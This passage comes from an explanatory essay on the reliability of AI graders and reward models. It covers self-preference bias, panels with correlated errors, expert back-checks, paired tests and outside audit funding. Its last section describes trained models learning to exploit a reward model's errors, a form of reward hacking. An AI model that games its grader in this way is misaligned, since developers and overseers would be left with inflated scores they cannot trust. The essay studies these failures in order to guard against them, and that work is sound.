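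The graders' bigger problem was that they often missed bad code. In Li's main test, which covered 35 agents and showed the graders only the code, they passed between 40% and 66% of a typical agent's failed fixes. Hiding the agent's claims can't help much if the grader doesn't recognize a failed fix, but it might matter more when the grader has only a written report to go on.

Hiding names doesn't stop graders from favoring their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered doctors' questions and then ranked all eight answers. Bias was the average rank an answer got from the other seven models, minus the rank its own model gave it. If the others ranked an answer fourth on average and its own model ranked it second, the bias was two places. On 200 questions, the average bias was 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown.

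In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) also kept graders from recognizing their own writing style by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from the same list of 200. After adjusting for quality and excluding two graders that put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores, they found that graders did not favor their own selections overall when there were no labels. But labeling a selection as the grader's own instead of another model's raised its scores by 0.29 to 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, regardless of which model had made it.

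Hiding the author from the grader removes the effect of the author's name, but the grader may still prefer a familiar style. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) acknowledges this limit. It proposes locking in graders' scores before revealing which models they graded, so outsiders can verify that the graders did not have the names.

### Describing success before seeing the work

An appraiser could choose comparable sales before opening the contract. Andrade and colleagues tested something similar with AI graders. The grader first saw the task and the starting screen and described what a good attempt should include, without having to complete the task itself. Then, given that description, it judged the agent's attempt.

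The table compares ordinary grading with the two-step method for four of the 14 graders.

| Grader | Failed attempts caught | Successful attempts approved | Overstatement of success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% → 65% | 96% → 92% | 37 → 17 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% → 76% | 94% → 88% | 27 → 12 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% → 78% | 90% → 87% | 19 → 10 points |
| GPT-5 | 78% → 87% | 86% → 85% | 8 → 2 points |

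The method made graders stricter, so they also rejected more attempts that the checking scripts had counted as successes. Some of these were lucky guesses, such as buying the first product in the list without comparing prices.

Agents also did better with feedback from a two-step grader. An agent completed 45% of the website tasks alone, 46% with an ordinary grader, and 54% with a two-step grader. The evidence for the two-step method is weaker for human evaluators, since Moore and colleagues found no detectable benefit when auditors gave their own figure before judging the client's.

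### Unrelated graders, panels and random assignment

The simplest rule for assigning graders is that a model should not grade its own answers or those of closely related models. In Ansari and colleagues' test, graders ranked answers from their own company's models an average of 1.27 places higher than other companies' graders did. That average includes each model's bias toward its own answers, so it is unclear how much graders favor other models from the same company.

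Another option is to use a panel of models as the grader. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) found that a panel of three small models from different companies generally agreed with people better than GPT-4 did, at less than a seventh of the cost. But one member alone did about as well as the whole panel on some questions, and giving GPT-4 better instructions removed much of its disadvantage.

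Later tests found that panels contain much less independent evidence than their size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge, for example, whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. If *k* is the number of graders and *r* is the average correlation between their errors, the number of effective votes is

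n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Nine graders with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more graders with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent graders of that quality would almost never all be wrong together.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time on the first set of questions, and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. But a developer can't know in advance which grader will be best, and a panel offers some protection against choosing a bad one.

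Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, got only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes from 32 graders. They also found that replacing up to two members of a five- or seven-member panel increased its diversity by 25% to 56%, by their measure, and its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The members they removed were among the most accurate individually, but made the same mistakes as others on the panel. Choosing different companies' models is not enough to prevent shared errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten graders provided about 3.5 effective votes, and errors were still shared after changes to the model family or the style of the instructions.

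Panels of graders help most when their members err in opposite directions. In one of Li's tests, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as customer-service agents handling retail requests, and GPT-4o's true success rate was 9 points lower than Claude's. One grader, GPT-6 Sol, scored GPT-4o 17.8 points higher than Claude, partly because it penalized Claude for a habit that the official scoring ignored. The three other graders exaggerated Claude's lead. When at least three of the four had to approve an attempt, the estimated difference was 0.5 points off. On the coding tasks, where the graders tended to make the same mistakes, a majority vote was no better than a typical single grader.

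Random assignment, part of the Gujarat trial, seems untested for AI graders. It would stop a developer from picking the most lenient grader, but it would not remove a bias that all the graders share. With ordinary grading, the four graders in the table overstated success by 8 to 37 points, so choosing among them at random would still overstate it by about 23 points on average. A developer comparing two models should also use the same grader for both, because a difference between graders could look like a difference in quality between the models.

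### Back-checks by experts

In a back-check, experts grade a random sample of the same answers without seeing the AI grader's verdicts. Suppose the grader passes 900 of 1,000 answers. Experts check 100 of the passes, drawn at random, and reject 12. If 88% of all the passes deserve to stand, that is 0.88 × 900, or 792 answers. The margin of error at the usual 95% level is

900 × 1.96 × √(0.88 × 0.12 / 100) ≈ 57

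The true number is therefore probably between 735 and 849. Checking about 300 passes would cut the margin roughly in half.

This calculation counts only the good answers that the grader passed. The 100 rejected answers may also include good ones, so experts should sample those too. If they check 50 of the rejected answers and approve 10, about 20 of the 100 deserved to pass, and the estimated number of good answers rises to 812.

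Several studies have had experts check AI graders, with very different results. *Beyond Scalars* (2026) reports that people agreed with more than 95% of 100 randomly chosen verdicts on questions with definite answers. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), people agreed with the grader on 88% of legal questions. The grader wrongly passed only 0.9% of the answers but wrongly failed 10.8%. Checking only the passes would have made it look almost perfect, although more than a quarter of its rejections were mistaken. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), by contrast, GPT-4o scored answers to a Polish legal exam higher than the official examiners did.

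If experts have measured a grader's errors, a developer can correct its results. Let *q* be the share of answers the grader passes, *s* the share of good answers it passes, and *f* the share of bad answers it passes. The true share of good answers is then

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a grader passes 95% of good answers and 60% of bad ones. If it passes 90% of all answers, then (0.90 − 0.60) ÷ (0.95 − 0.60), or about 86%, of the answers are good. But these error rates may not hold for the next model. If the grader still passes 95% of the new model's good answers but passes 70% of its bad ones, a 90% pass rate means that only 80% of its answers are good.

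Li found that reusing old error rates in this way made 59 of 60 comparisons between versions of coding agents less accurate and raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. One reason is that stronger agents' failed fixes were more convincing. On the same tasks, the graders accepted failed fixes from the better half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. Each new model therefore needs its own back-check. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) likewise advises evaluators not to share one set of error rates across models without justification.

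Back-checks also don't save much expert work. With 80 tasks checked per comparison, adding the AI grader's verdicts to the known results narrowed the margin of error by only about 5%. Nor do the checks deter an AI grader. The Gujarat auditors knew that someone might repeat their measurements, so they could choose to measure more carefully. A fixed AI grader makes the same mistakes whether or not anyone checks it, so the developer has to correct, retrain or replace it.

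### Reporting a range

An evaluator can report "735 to 849 good answers" instead of "900 passes". If a model needs 800 good answers to qualify, the range shows that the evidence doesn't settle whether it does. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a method for correcting a grader's results and calculating such ranges.

A range is useful only if it accounts for the grader's errors. In Li's coding comparisons, 95% ranges based only on graders' verdicts contained the true difference 80% of the time. Ranges that also used 80 randomly chosen tasks with known results contained it 94% of the time. In eight of the 60 comparisons, the graders' range indicated an improvement that the automated tests could not establish. For example, GPT-6 Sol judged a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent 9.6 points better after a change that made its true success rate 0.4 points lower, give or take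 about 5 points.

Using a panel of graders can make an uncertainty range misleadingly narrow. If ten graders each judge the same 100 pairs of answers, they cast 1,000 votes on only 100 pairs. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that treating every vote as separate evidence made the results look more certain than they were.

These tests show which ranges are accurate, but not whether ranges make developers more cautious. A developer who wants a model to pass could still quote the top of the range. Requiring the bottom of the range to exceed the pass mark would prevent this, and would encourage developers to pay for more checks by experts.

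### Running the same test with and without the target

The most direct way to detect evaluator capture is to run the same evaluation twice, once with the client's number and once without it. This is easy with an AI grader, which starts each run with no memory of the last. An appraiser can't forget a contract price, so a lender would have to pay a second appraiser, and paired appraisals of the same house are rare.

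Researchers already use paired tests to study AI graders. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) describes giving a grader identical documents under six file names. In a preliminary test, the grader scored documents 0.24 points lower when the file name credited an AI model than when it credited a person.

AI graders also change their verdicts by chance. When Li repeated the grading with the same instructions, only 88% to 92% of verdicts stayed the same. A test should therefore count changes in both directions. Suppose a developer grades 1,000 answers with and without a claim that the model has passed. With the claim, 60 answers change from fail to pass and 20 from pass to fail. If the claim had no effect, the 80 changes should split about evenly, with roughly 31 to 49 in each direction, so 60 is well outside the expected range.

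A paired test can also look for a spike at a pass mark, such as 70 out of 100. Suppose a grader gives 40 answers a score of 69 and 40 a score of 70 when it isn't told the pass mark, but gives 10 a 69 and 90 a 70 when it is. A general tendency to give round numbers is unlikely to explain the 50 extra scores of 70, because it would affect both runs. The developer can see which answers moved up to 70 and ask experts whether they deserved it. No one appears to have tried this version of the test.

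Paired tests miss any bias present in both runs. A grader biased toward its own writing style will favor it with or without a name attached. When the two verdicts differ, the tests also don't show which is right, since the added information may be useful. The developer still needs experts or known correct answers to determine that.

### Who chooses the grader, and who pays outside evaluators

Within an AI company, a team that wants to release a model could try several graders and report only the most favorable result. The company could prevent this by having another team choose the grader before anyone sees the results. It could also keep a record of every grader tried. The case for both precautions rests on an analogy with the rules that separate loan officers from appraisers.

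Outside evaluators have a more familiar conflict of interest, because the company they evaluate may pay them or control their access to the model. Internal evaluation has problems too. In Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence criticizes the practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

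The most detailed recent proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). It sets out levels of assurance that show how much confidence an audit deserves, and discusses alternatives to having the audited company pay. Its authors include Miles Brundage of AVERI, an institute that former OpenAI staff founded to set standards for AI audits. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, the paper's eight principles include independence, access to information and continuous monitoring.

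A common fund is one way to change who pays evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading AI companies pool money for outside assessments, because donations have been unpredictable and too small. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, would organize its founding members to provide the first money. The plan resembles the central pool in Gujarat, but there the researchers also assigned the auditors at random. If the companies that fill the pool can influence which evaluators it hires, a strict evaluator could still lose work.

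Access may be as important as money. Independent auditors typically get only the same access to a model as paying customers, and companies rarely let them examine training data or code, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access, since it could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. But a company that controls access can also give more of it to lenient evaluators. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), its members use outside assessment "where appropriate", which leaves much of the decision to the developer.

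Governments have begun to support independent evaluation. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, has published best practices for outside evaluators. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has started a program that evaluates models on blind datasets. Keeping test questions from developers makes it harder to train a model to pass them but does not make the evaluator independent.

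The law does less to separate the roles of developer and evaluator. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators to assess catastrophic risks, but it does not require them to use any. The European Union's AI Act makes developers evaluate the most capable general-purpose models and lets them do so themselves.

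### When the grader trains another model

The comparison with appraisers is weakest for reward models. A reward model has no fees or career, so flat pay and the threat of losing a license have no direct counterpart. The closest equivalent to paying appraisers for accuracy is retraining the reward model on experts' verdicts. But a reward model can become unreliable even without a stake in the result, because training pushes the model it scores toward answers that exploit the reward model's errors.

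Blinding the reward model to who wrote an answer doesn't prevent the trained model from benefiting from the reward model's errors. A panel of graders helps only to the extent that its members make different errors. If a grader's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score among 100 equally good answers is about 2.5 points too high on average. Averaging the scores of nine such graders would reduce this excess to about 0.8 points if their errors were independent, but only to about 1.7 points if their errors had the correlation of 0.391 that Kohli measured. Nine copies of the same model that made identical errors would not reduce it at all.

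Back-checks have to continue throughout training, because a reward model that wrongly approves 5% of answers at the start may approve many more wrong answers once the trained model has learned to produce the kind it approves. Experts can catch this by grading a fresh random sample of answers after each round, and the developer can stop training when the experts' scores begin to fall. The developer has to keep these grades out of the training data so that the check stays independent.

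Even experts may become less reliable over time. Earlier research cited by Li found that training a model on human feedback can make people more likely to approve its wrong answers. So the final check should, where possible, include something other than an opinion, such as the result of running the code.
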